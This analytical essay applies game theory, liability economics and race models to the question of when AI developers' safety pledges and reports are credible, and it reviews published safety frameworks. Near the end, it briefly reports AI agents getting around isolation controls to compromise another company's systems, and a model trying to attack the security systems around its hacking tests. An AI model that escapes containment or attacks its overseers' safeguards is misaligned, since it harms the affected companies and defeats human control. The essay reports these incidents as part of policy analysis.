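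Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt. According to Clark and colleagues, Farrell had earlier found Aumann's argument compelling if the speaker chooses her action before she speaks, but thought the matter unclear if she speaks first. If Artemis has not yet decided and expects Calliope to believe her promise to hunt stag, she does best to hunt stag and so has no reason to lie.

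Schlag and Vida's *Believing When Credible* (2020) formalizes this intuition. In their model, listeners believe statements whenever doing so is consistent with everyone's incentives. If Artemis speaks before choosing, both players hunt stag. If she has already chosen in secret, her words do not help, because she would claim to have chosen stag either way.

Other theorists reach different answers because they assume different things about the listener. Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, lets players talk for as long as they like and assumes that self-committing announcements are credible from the start, so sensible conversation leads to an efficient outcome. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, assumes that players share a language but lets the listener doubt the speaker's intentions. In games like the stag hunt, where the speaker wants the same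 response whatever they plan to do, talk then rules out none of the outcomes that were reasonable without it. Aumann's objection is therefore strongest when listeners have reason to suspect that the speaker is planning something other than what they announced. It also has some laboratory support, since Clark and colleagues found that promises helped much less in a game with this problem than in a similar one without it.

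Firms can face the same difficulty. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competitors saying, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The agreement can hold if each firm cuts output until the other cheats, and both then go back to competing. But a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept, because it profits until the rival finds out. The proposal would be self-signaling only if the aftermath of cheating were sufficiently worse than never having cooperated. Farrell and Rabin do not conclude that such talk is harmless, and they note that antitrust law disapproves of it. Similarly, if two AI developers agreed to slow down, one that secretly pressed ahead would gain from the other's restraint.

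When a company makes a pledge about a model that does not yet exist, outsiders cannot tell whether it is still undecided or has already chosen to release the model whatever the tests show. Such pledges seem to favor Farrell's side because the developer speaks years before it has to act, but this uncertainty weakens that support.

### When listeners do not know what the speaker wants

In Aumann's game, the listener only imagines that the speaker might break the promise. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) build this possibility into the game by supposing that the speaker may be one of several types, including one that will never do what it promises. Listeners then have to allow for that type, and standard theory can show whether the speaker's words are informative.

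Their main example involves two firms deciding whether to invest. Each firm earns 100 from its investment if both invest and nothing if it invests alone. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. A firm with costs of 110 never invests. Even if the low-cost type were certain to invest, the second firm would expect

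4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10

from investing, so without communication neither firm invests.

Now suppose the first firm can speak before they choose. Suppose also that each firm's investment imposes a cost of 1 on the other, perhaps because they do business together and each has to adapt to the other's new software. A high-cost firm does not want its partner to invest, so it admits that its costs are high. A low-cost firm can then credibly report its low costs, both firms invest, and each gets 9.

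If each firm's investment instead brings the other a benefit of 1, a high-cost firm wants its partner to invest, so it claims to have low costs. The claim then carries no information, and neither firm invests. Two low-cost firms end up with 0 instead of 9, even though the benefit each would get from the other's investment has risen by 2.

Baliga and Morris credit a colleague, V. Bhaskar, with noticing that only the side effect on the high-cost firm matters. The low-cost firm and the listener can both benefit from each other's investment, provided that the high-cost firm, which will not invest, is harmed when its partner does. Applied to AI pledges, this means that a careful company can gain a great deal from being believed without making its pledge less informative, as long as a company that would break the pledge does not also gain.

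*Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) describes a case closer to an AI race. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and only one knows whether demand is high or low. When demand is high, they face a prisoner's dilemma. When it is low, they face a stag hunt in which the best outcome is for both to stay out. In one version, the informed firm's promise to stay out would be self-signaling if everyone knew that demand was low. But when demand is high, that firm will enter anyway, and its payoff is 6 if its rival stays out and 2 if its rival enters. It therefore makes the same promise, and if the firms meet only once, the rival should ignore it.

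Someone who hears a developer promise to slow down if others do has a similar problem. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), when one lab weakens its safety standards, others face market incentives to follow. This would be true both in a stag hunt, where each company would rather be careful as long as the others are, and in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would cut corners even if the others did not.

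### A careful developer and a racing one

Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be careful or racing. A careful developer would hold back a model that failed its danger test, while a racing one would release it. Either can pledge to hold back such a model, and making the pledge does not in itself change the developer's payoff. The table gives each developer's payoff, depending on whether outsiders believe it and what they then do.

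| Developer | Outsiders do not believe it | Outsiders believe it and respond with goodwill | Outsiders believe it and write the pledge into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Racing | 3 | 5 | 1 |

If being believed brings a developer only goodwill, such as more customers, more job applicants and less attention from regulators, the careful developer and the racing one both gain 2 from it. Both therefore make the pledge, so outsiders who hear it still think there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful, even when the developer is telling the truth.

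Now suppose legislators have not regulated because they doubt any leading company could work under such a rule. If they believe the pledge, they take it as evidence that a company can, and make the rule binding on the whole industry. The careful developer then gets 4, because it would have held back the model anyway and the law stops rivals from releasing theirs. The racing developer gets 1, because it can no longer release a model that fails the test, so it prefers to say nothing and get 3. Only the careful developer pledges, so outsiders who hear a pledge can be sure the developer is careful.

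The pledge is still cheap talk, because the law comes only later, as a response from people who believed the pledge. But it now carries information, because a developer that would break it would lose something if outsiders believed it.

In practice, no developer can be certain that legislators will act. Let *L* be the probability that a believed pledge leads to a law, and suppose that it otherwise brings goodwill. A racing developer then expects

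1 × *L* + 5 × (1 − *L*) = 5 − 4*L*

from making the pledge, compared with 3 from silence. It will pledge whenever *L* is below 1/2. At 30%, for example, it expects 3.8. A company that thinks it can lobby a bill to death therefore has little to fear from promising what the bill would require. If one in five racing developers think a law unlikely enough to risk the pledge, the chance that a developer making it is careful is 83%, as calculated earlier.

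Whether a pledge is believable also depends on how outsiders treat silence. If only careful developers pledge, silence reveals that a developer is racing, and legislators may respond with a harsher rule. Suppose that rule would leave the racing developer with 0. If the developer thinks the chance of the harsher rule is above two-thirds, it expects less than 1 from silence and will pledge even if pledging is certain to bring the milder law. Pressure on every company to sign the same pledge can therefore make signing less informative, even if the pressure gets useful rules passed.

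The careful developer must also want outsiders to believe it. If complying with the law were so burdensome that the developer's payoff fell from 4 to 1, it would do better to stay silent and get 2. Baliga and Morris describe a similar failure when one firm's investment lowers the other's payoff by 11. A first firm with low costs would then prefer that neither invest, so it pretends its costs are high. Likewise, a developer that intends to hold back dangerous models may avoid saying so if it expects the resulting law to be badly written.

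### When a pledge adds something

A pledge to withhold a model gives outsiders no new information if they already know what the developer stands to gain or lose and those incentives determine what it will do. They expect a careful developer to withhold the model with or without a pledge, and they expect a developer in a race with competitors to release it either way. Outsiders may learn more from the developer's financial accounts, or from finding out who controls its board, than from any statement of intent.

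The restaurant example is consistent with this. Roberto knows all of Susan's payoffs and still learns something, because she has three equally good places to go and he does not know which she has picked. Developers also make choices like this, such as which of several equally good tests to run or which day to publish the results. Outsiders can readily believe pledges about these choices, but they learn little from them about whether a developer will hold back a profitable model.

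In a stag hunt, the right action depends on what others do, and there is more than one stable outcome even when the players know each other's incentives. An announcement may still be unnecessary. Schlag and Vida find that one player can infer that the other will hunt stag merely from the fact that the other could have credibly announced it.

A pledge can tell outsiders which kind of developer they face only if developers that would break it prefer not to be believed. Baliga and Morris prove a strict version of this: if the listener has only two possible responses and every type of speaker prefers the same one, whatever it plans to do itself, the speaker's statements convey no information in any equilibrium. Legislators deciding whether to leave an industry alone would learn nothing from its companies' pledges if every company wanted them to do so.

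The rule has exceptions when listeners have more choices. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, listeners have three possible responses, which all speakers rank the same way. One message brings the speaker's favorite response four times in five and the least favorite the rest of the time, while the other always brings the middle one. A speaker's choice of message can reveal how willing they are to gamble. In principle, companies that all disliked regulation could similarly differ in how much they would risk to avoid it. But Baliga and Morris call such communication very fragile, and it requires listeners to choose at random in exactly the right proportions.

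Another exception arises when both parties speak. In an example with three levels of cost, every firm wants the other to invest, yet their messages still carry information. Firms with middling costs send one message, while the lowest-cost firms, which are the most willing to invest, send the same message as the highest-cost firms, which never do. If AI developers' pledges worked like this, outsiders would learn something from them but could not tell the most careful companies from the most reckless.

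An outsider can therefore test most pledges by asking whether a company that meant to break the promise would lose anything if people believed it. If not, the promise is no evidence that the company is careful.

### When different people make the pledge and keep it

In these examples, whoever makes the promise also decides whether to keep it. A company's leaders may leave, or change their minds under pressure from investors and competitors, before a model fails a test. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks whether the sender of an AI company's signals is the organization or the individual developers. Rosenstock argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal intent on their own, because to do so they would have to reliably accompany ethical behavior. A statement can also mislead even if no one meant to deceive.

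Talk can still be useful when one self sends the message and another acts. *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture* (Zultan, 2011) models the speaker this way and finds that full communication is possible if the message comes before the action, but none is possible if it comes after. The more serious difficulty is that later leaders may want different things from those who made the promise.

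Suppose that all careful developers make a certain pledge and no racing developers do. By the time a model fails its test, 60% of the careful developers are still willing to hold it back, and 10% of the racing developers have become willing to. An outsider who thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or racing puts the chance that it will hold the model back at 35%, the average of the two. Hearing the pledge raises this estimate to 60%, and silence lowers it to 10%. An outsider who hears the pledge therefore knows that the developer is careful today, but is still quite unsure whether it will hold the model back.

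The pledge would become useless as a forecast only if the two kinds of company were equally likely to hold back the model in the end. This could happen if competition pushed every company towards the same conduct, as Gallagher's argument about commercial pressure implies. Outsiders therefore need to judge both a company's current character and how long it will last.

Changes of leadership also make pledges less informative about the company today. Suppose a racing chief executive is certain that a pledge will lead to a law, but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will leave before it takes effect. If she counts only the goodwill in that case, she expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 from pledging, compared with 3 from silence. She therefore makes the pledge, although her successor will probably have to deal with the law.

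A careful leader may instead want to bind her successors. The essay *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria* compares a person at different times to separate selves who may not cooperate. Someone who wants to get up at six but expects to prefer sleeping in sets an alarm, or several. A leader who fears her successors will race has a similar reason to welcome a law that would still apply after she leaves.

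Even without a law, people's belief in the pledge may give later leaders a reason to keep it. Suppose engineers join a company because they believe its pledge, and would leave if it released a model that had failed its test. If the release would earn the company 3 but losing those engineers would cost it 4, its leaders will hold the model back even if they do not care about the danger. The pledge is then self-committing. Outsiders who can see how much the company depends on those engineers can expect it to keep the pledge, even if they do not know whether it is careful or racing.

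## Where developers' interest in avoiding catastrophe matches the public's and where it does not

How much outsiders can learn from a developer's report or pledge depends on how far the developer's interests differ from theirs. The examples so far have assumed the size of that difference. The decisions that matter are about how much risk to accept, and a company and the public can disagree about that even though both want to avoid a catastrophe.

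### The highest risk each side would accept

We can measure the disagreement by asking each side for its release threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still want a model released. Call what a side gains from the release *G*, what it loses in a catastrophe *L*, and the probability of catastrophe *p*. The release is worthwhile for that side as long as *G* exceeds *p* × *L*, so its threshold is *G*/*L*. (If a catastrophe also wiped out the gain, the threshold would be *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *G*.)

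The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects to gain $50 billion from releasing a model and can lose at most its entire value, $1.75 trillion, so releasing is worth the risk to the developer if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.9%. Society gains $500 billion from the release, but a catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion, so the release is worth the risk to society only if that chance is below 0.5%.

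| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain or loss | Society's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +$46.5 billion | +$300 billion |
| 1% | +$32.5 billion | −$500 billion |
| 5% | −$37.5 billion | −$4,500 billion |

The developer and the public both want the model released if its risk of causing a catastrophe is below 0.5%, and neither does if the risk is above 2.9%. Between those thresholds, the developer gains from a release and the public loses. Though narrow, this range covers the risks people are most likely to argue about, since few companies would seriously consider releasing a model they thought had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The conflict also limits what the developer can credibly report, because the developer would like outsiders to treat any model with a risk below 2.9% as safe enough.

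Only the ratio of gain to loss matters. In this example, society gains ten times as much as the developer but has 57 times as much to lose.

### Losses beyond what a company owns

The developer's threshold is higher mainly because the developer cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects people and firms that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 who faces a $100,000 judgment treats it as a $30,000 judgment, because the court cannot collect the rest. In another example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility would never pay more than $100 million.

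The cap affects both whether a company goes ahead and how carefully it operates. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. In the example, that is worth $500 billion to society but only $8.75 billion to the developer, so if the safeguard costs $15 billion, the developer will not install it. Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, installing it frees the developer from the whole liability. At a risk of 1%, that is worth $17.5 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs. This requires the court to know which safeguards to expect.

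Smaller companies have less to lose. A developer worth $175 billion that stood to gain the same $50 billion would accept a risk of 29%. A company's interests therefore move closer to the public's as it becomes more valuable, unless its gain from each release grows just as fast.

Companies will not necessarily close the gap by buying insurance. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk and could not pay for the full harm buys no insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages it would never have had to pay. Legislators could instead require a minimum level of assets, though no company could set aside $100 trillion. Shavell (2005) found that such a requirement keeps some parties with few assets out of dangerous activities, but also excludes some whose activities would have been worth the risk.

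### The gain from being first

Competition raises the developer's threshold further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), delaying a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If the example developer would lose $100 billion to competitors by delaying, its gain from releasing rises from $50 billion to $150 billion, and its threshold rises from 2.9% to 8.6%. Society's threshold hardly changes, because customers who switch companies still use AI.

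The prize could be much larger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year." He called this "the trap" because it makes restraint so difficult. If being first earned the example developer $1 trillion, it would accept a 57% risk.

Competition can set each developer's interest against the group's even if nobody outside the industry is at risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize, where one that ignores safety works faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If it works 1.5 times as fast, the two do best as a group by both ignoring safety when the risk of disaster is below 33%, and each chooses safety on its own when the risk is above 78%. Between 33%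 and 78%, they would do better as a group if both were safe, but developers who copy whichever strategy earns more end up ignoring safety. The disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it. If it also hurt the public, the conflict would begin at a risk well below 33%.

Developers may also believe that a rival would cause the harm anyway. Suppose a rival will release a similar model with a 2% risk of catastrophe if the example developer holds back, and a catastrophe would ruin both companies. The developer then faces a 2% risk even if it holds back, so it will release its own model at any risk up to 4.9%. The public's threshold also rises, from 0.5% to 2%, because the public would rather have the safer of the two models.

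Both calculations assume that the developer's release prevents the rival's. If both companies release, the public faces both risks, which total almost 4% if each is 2%. The belief that the other company is more dangerous is also convenient for the person who holds it, and two companies that believe this about each other cannot both be right.

### When the people in charge share the danger

These thresholds count only the developer's money, but a large enough catastrophe would also kill the people who make its decisions, along with its staff and everyone else. Bankruptcy cannot limit that loss. A chief executive who is already rich might think that ten times her fortune would make her life 1% better. If she would gain nothing else, she should refuse any release with more than a 1% chance of killing her, although the company's finances alone would justify a risk of up to 2.9%. Shareholders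 would also lose their lives and their other investments. Even an accident that killed nobody at the company could lead governments to shut down the whole industry, so each developer also has reason to fear its rivals' accidents.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much caution the fear of losing the industry could produce by itself. Their model has two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever.

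Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that the risk is the same no matter how far the firms get ahead of safety research. The results then imply the following.

| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | The firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace |
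| 2.5% to 5% | Either racing or keeping to a safe pace can be stable |
| Above 5% | Keeping to a safe pace is stable, and constant racing is not |

In the middle range, as in a stag hunt, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Faster safety research helps because a firm that keeps to a safe pace then sacrifices less growth. If safety research moved nine-tenths as fast as a racing firm, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.5% and 1%. Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm with hidden internal models can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier if firms took any of the harm to society into account, so the result does not depend on firms' good character.

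Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes catastrophe much more likely, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation is a workable alternative. AGI here means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. On this view, racing is in nobody's self-interest. If so, developers and the public mostly want the same thing, and the main obstacle is that some developers have misjudged their own interests.

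This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller catastrophes. A disaster that killed a million people at random would have about a one in 8,000 chance of killing any particular executive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the public is also exposed when the risk is low. The firms in the example would race at a 2% annual risk, even though that adds up to an 18% chance of disaster over ten years.

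Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, challenges the argument even when the catastrophe is extinction. If a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, a company that waits will suffer the same catastrophe as it would by going first. Because the harm is the same either way, it doesn't affect the company's choice between leading and following.

Suppose that deploying costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of going safely, that a disaster would cost each of two companies $1 trillion, and that the runner-up gets nothing. In Tan's model, a company deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than

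10 / 0.9 = $11 billion.

A company with no rival would wait until the prize also covered its own expected loss, at $122 billion. Someone acting for both companies would wait for $233 billion. Doubling the cost of disaster roughly doubles both figures, but the threshold for a company facing a rival stays at $11 billion. Tan's calculation counts only the two companies' losses, so someone acting for the whole public would wait longer still.

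A company that trusts itself more than its rival is even quicker to deploy. Suppose it thinks its own chance of success is 90% and its rival's is 89%. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, going first appears to save it 1% of that, or $10 billion. That covers the entire cost of deploying, so the company would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this saving the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the feared disaster, so the people who worry most about catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public remarks by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

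Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about what happens after a company holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting only changes who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can see what the other does and respond, so one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first, but objects that it describes a choice made before the race has started. Whether shared danger restrains developers therefore depends on whether they can see each other slowing down in time to do the same.

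Statements from people in the industry are consistent with a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe that no company can safely act on alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

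In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Limiting the pace of development, however, would require coordination among companies, and some forms of that coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that both rivals supported the call. Their support is some evidence that developers would welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone, but it required little of them and committed neither to slowing down first.

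### Different values and different estimates

A developer could care about everyone equally and still accept risks that the public would reject. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what risk of immediate human extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. They compared ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with the much faster growth that might follow if AI could do all human work. In the cases below, the planner discounts future well-being at 3% a year.

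| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Risk accepted for 5% growth | Risk accepted for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of 1) | 8.7% | 45% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 1.5) | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 2) | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

In the first row, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so the benefits of growth have no limit. In the other two rows, well-being approaches a ceiling, and even enormous wealth cannot make up for much risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which match most estimates of individual behavior, though they warn that these estimates may not apply to the survival of humanity. They think a few political leaders or chief executives will probably make the real decision, and that these people's careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential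 risk. If such a leader's values matched the first row and the public's matched the second, the leader would accept about 160 times as much risk for the same 30% growth, even without being more selfish than the public.

People inside the industry also expect AI to bring larger gains. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff to mostly the same questions. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In an economic model, the median respondent's answers implied US growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

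If those rates lasted indefinitely, then under Growiec and Prettner's formula a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.24% given the staff's expectations and 0.11% given the public's. With a risk aversion of 1, the figures would be 31% and 10%. The difference in expectations therefore roughly doubles or triples the threshold, which matters much less than the difference in values. The survey covered only one developer, which may not be typical.

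Disagreement about the risk can have the same effect as a difference in interests. Suppose a developer shares society's threshold of 0.5% but, given the same evidence, always estimates a quarter of the risk that outsiders would. It will release models whose risk outsiders would put as high as 2%. Its reports will also be too reassuring, even though it believes them. An outsider who knew how optimistic the developer was could correct its figures by multiplying them by four, but outsiders rarely know this.

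Even estimates that are right on average cause trouble when several companies can each release a model. Suppose five developers have the public's values, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases such a model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic party decides for everyone.

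Developers' leaders do not seem to play down the danger in public. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement, quoted by Tan, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority." In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

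Such warnings are hard to compare with a release threshold. The employees' statement gives no probability of losing control, and Amodei's warning is about what a badly behaved swarm could do, not how likely such a swarm is. A leader can sincerely describe AI as dangerous and still think her own company's next model carries very little of the risk. So if developers are too optimistic, it may be about their own products, where outsiders have the least evidence to correct them.

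### Who bears each kind of harm

Profit gives companies some reason to prevent everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms, and shows how profit-seeking might lead both the provider and the firms to invest in safety. But the model covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks. For larger harms, how closely a developer's interests match the public's depends on who is harmed and whether the developer bears any of the losses.

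| Harm | Who bears most of the loss | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Everyone in the worst case, otherwise whoever the system harms | Its entire value, and its people's lives in the worst case |
| Biological attack by someone using its model | The public | Its entire value, if anyone proves that the model helped |
| Cyberattack | Other companies and their customers | Damages that it may be able to pay |
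| Concentration of power in the developer | Everyone outside the company | Possibly nothing |

Developers' interests overlap most with the public's in the worst cases of losing control, because an AI system that escaped everyone's control would threaten its makers too. They overlap less in smaller incidents. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that every developer should act as though it had happened to them. He would hardly need to argue this if developers' own losses already gave them enough reason to act that way.

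Misuse leaves more of the loss with the public. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI could eventually help someone carry out a biological attack "with casualties potentially in the millions or more." If we value a life at $10 million, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, nearly six times what the example developer could pay. The attacker would also share the blame, and it might be impossible to show what the model contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

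A large developer could afford the damages from many cyberattacks, so its incentives depend more on whether it would have to pay them. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would cut the chance of an attack costing $300 billion from 20% to 10%. Expected damage would fall by $30 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would buy the safeguard. If victims had only a one in ten chance of tracing the attack and winning in court, the developer would expect to save just $3 billion and would not buy it. Better investigation of incidents can therefore bring a developer's interests closer to the public's, even if no one comes to care more about safety.

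The public also worries about harms that are not accidents. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the two most common fears were job loss (64%) and people coming to depend on AI for their thinking (56%). Developers earn money by selling systems that do people's work, so they have much less financial reason to prevent these harms than to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company.

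The danger that developers share with the public protects the public least against concentration of power, because the developer could be the one that gains. Amodei wrote in January that AI companies are "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, since they control large data centers and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the danger to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

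The testing law he proposes would let the government block models that pose unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would not cover the power of developers. He suggests that regulation could also help limit that power, as could internal checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Rivals, and employees who do not expect to share the power, have the same reason as the public to want such checks. But leaders who expected to benefit from their company dominating others would have no loss to weigh against the gain, so a higher probability of that outcome would make them keener to proceed.

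## What the published pledges say and which contents could be believed

Developers share the public's fear of the worst accidents but may accept more risk than the public would. A careless developer can therefore make some safety statements as readily as a careful one, but would lose something by making others. Most safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement, so judging each promise separately is more useful than asking whether a whole framework is trustworthy.

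Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on December 2, 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to revise its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025. In December 2025, METR compared version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Those companies may have changed their frameworks since.

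These frameworks, and the documents developers publish alongside them, contain six main kinds of statement: reports of test results, admissions against the developer's interest, unconditional promises to stop, conditional pledges, promises to disclose information or admit reviewers, and goals that the developer grades itself on. We can ask three questions about each. Would a careless developer want outsiders to believe it? If outsiders believed it, would that give the developer a reason to keep it? Could outsiders later tell whether the statement was true or the promise was kept? The first question tests whether a statement is self-signaling, and the second tests whether it is self-committing. The third matters because outsiders can punish a broken promise only if they find out about it.

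### Test results

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of Astra, a model the company released two days later. When testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

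A careless developer would also want outsiders to believe results like these, and being believed does not make the results true. Outsiders can partly check the results, because anyone with access to the released model can try to trick it. They would probably notice if the model refused far fewer requests than OpenAI reported, but they are less likely to notice if a company ran many tests and published only the flattering results.

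Suppose a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%. If a developer names one test in advance and its model passes, an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was safe should raise that to 75%. If the developer instead runs ten independent tests and publishes one pass, the outsider should raise the estimate only to 51%, because an unsafe model will pass at least one of the ten 97% of the time.

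### Admissions against interest

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other internal work in which its models used tools. Customers would not pay more for a model because of this gap, so a careless developer would prefer outsiders not to believe the admission. Such an admission can also expose a developer to legal costs. Three months later, California sued OpenAI over, among other things, its assurances of robust monitoring.

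OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. This admission came after the attack, when outsiders already had reason to suspect that something had gone wrong. Hugging Face could have reported the compromise itself, and a company gives up less by admitting something that others can reveal.

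On August 7, OpenAI volunteered a different kind of bad news. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest capability level in its framework. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it. But a model that can break into well-protected systems is also an impressive product. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Admitting that a model is powerful is therefore weaker evidence of candor than admitting that its safeguards are weak.

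Specific admissions also tell outsiders more than general ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe," which any developer could write. A more specific admission concerns severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that show up across many settings. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have such misalignment undetected, but if they did, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, and a company that wanted only to reassure readers would have chosen a stronger phrase.

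Outsiders learn about a present danger from a company's admission, but they learn little directly about whether the company will show restraint. The admission can, however, make the company's later silence more reassuring. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has found a serious problem. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to 8% if the developer discloses such problems 80% of the time, but only to 26% if it discloses them 20% of the time.

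### Promises to stop

Meta promises that if one of its models reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger, "we will stop development," as quoted by METR. METR also lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. It lists xAI as having conditions only for halting deployment, and xAI says that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which hardly commits it to using them. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

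These promises do not depend on what rivals do, but each developer decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." OpenAI's promise is especially loose if read literally, because the halt ends when the company has *specified* adequate safeguards. But another part of the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

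It is hard to tell from the Astra case whether a company has kept such a promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, but allowed those that did to continue. Whether that counted as halting further development depends on whether the new requirements were adequate for a Critical model, which OpenAI judged for itself.

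A promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check than a promise not to release one, because outsiders can see a release but usually cannot see a training run. Even to catch a company breaking the release promise, they would have to establish that the model was dangerous.

A careless developer would make an unenforced safety promise unless it expected a law to follow, and would keep it only if breaking it would do the developer more harm than good, for instance by causing engineers to leave. There is some evidence that developers expect breaking these promises to harm them. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, but later withdrew that promise. A company that expected no harm from breaking the promise would have had little reason to withdraw it.

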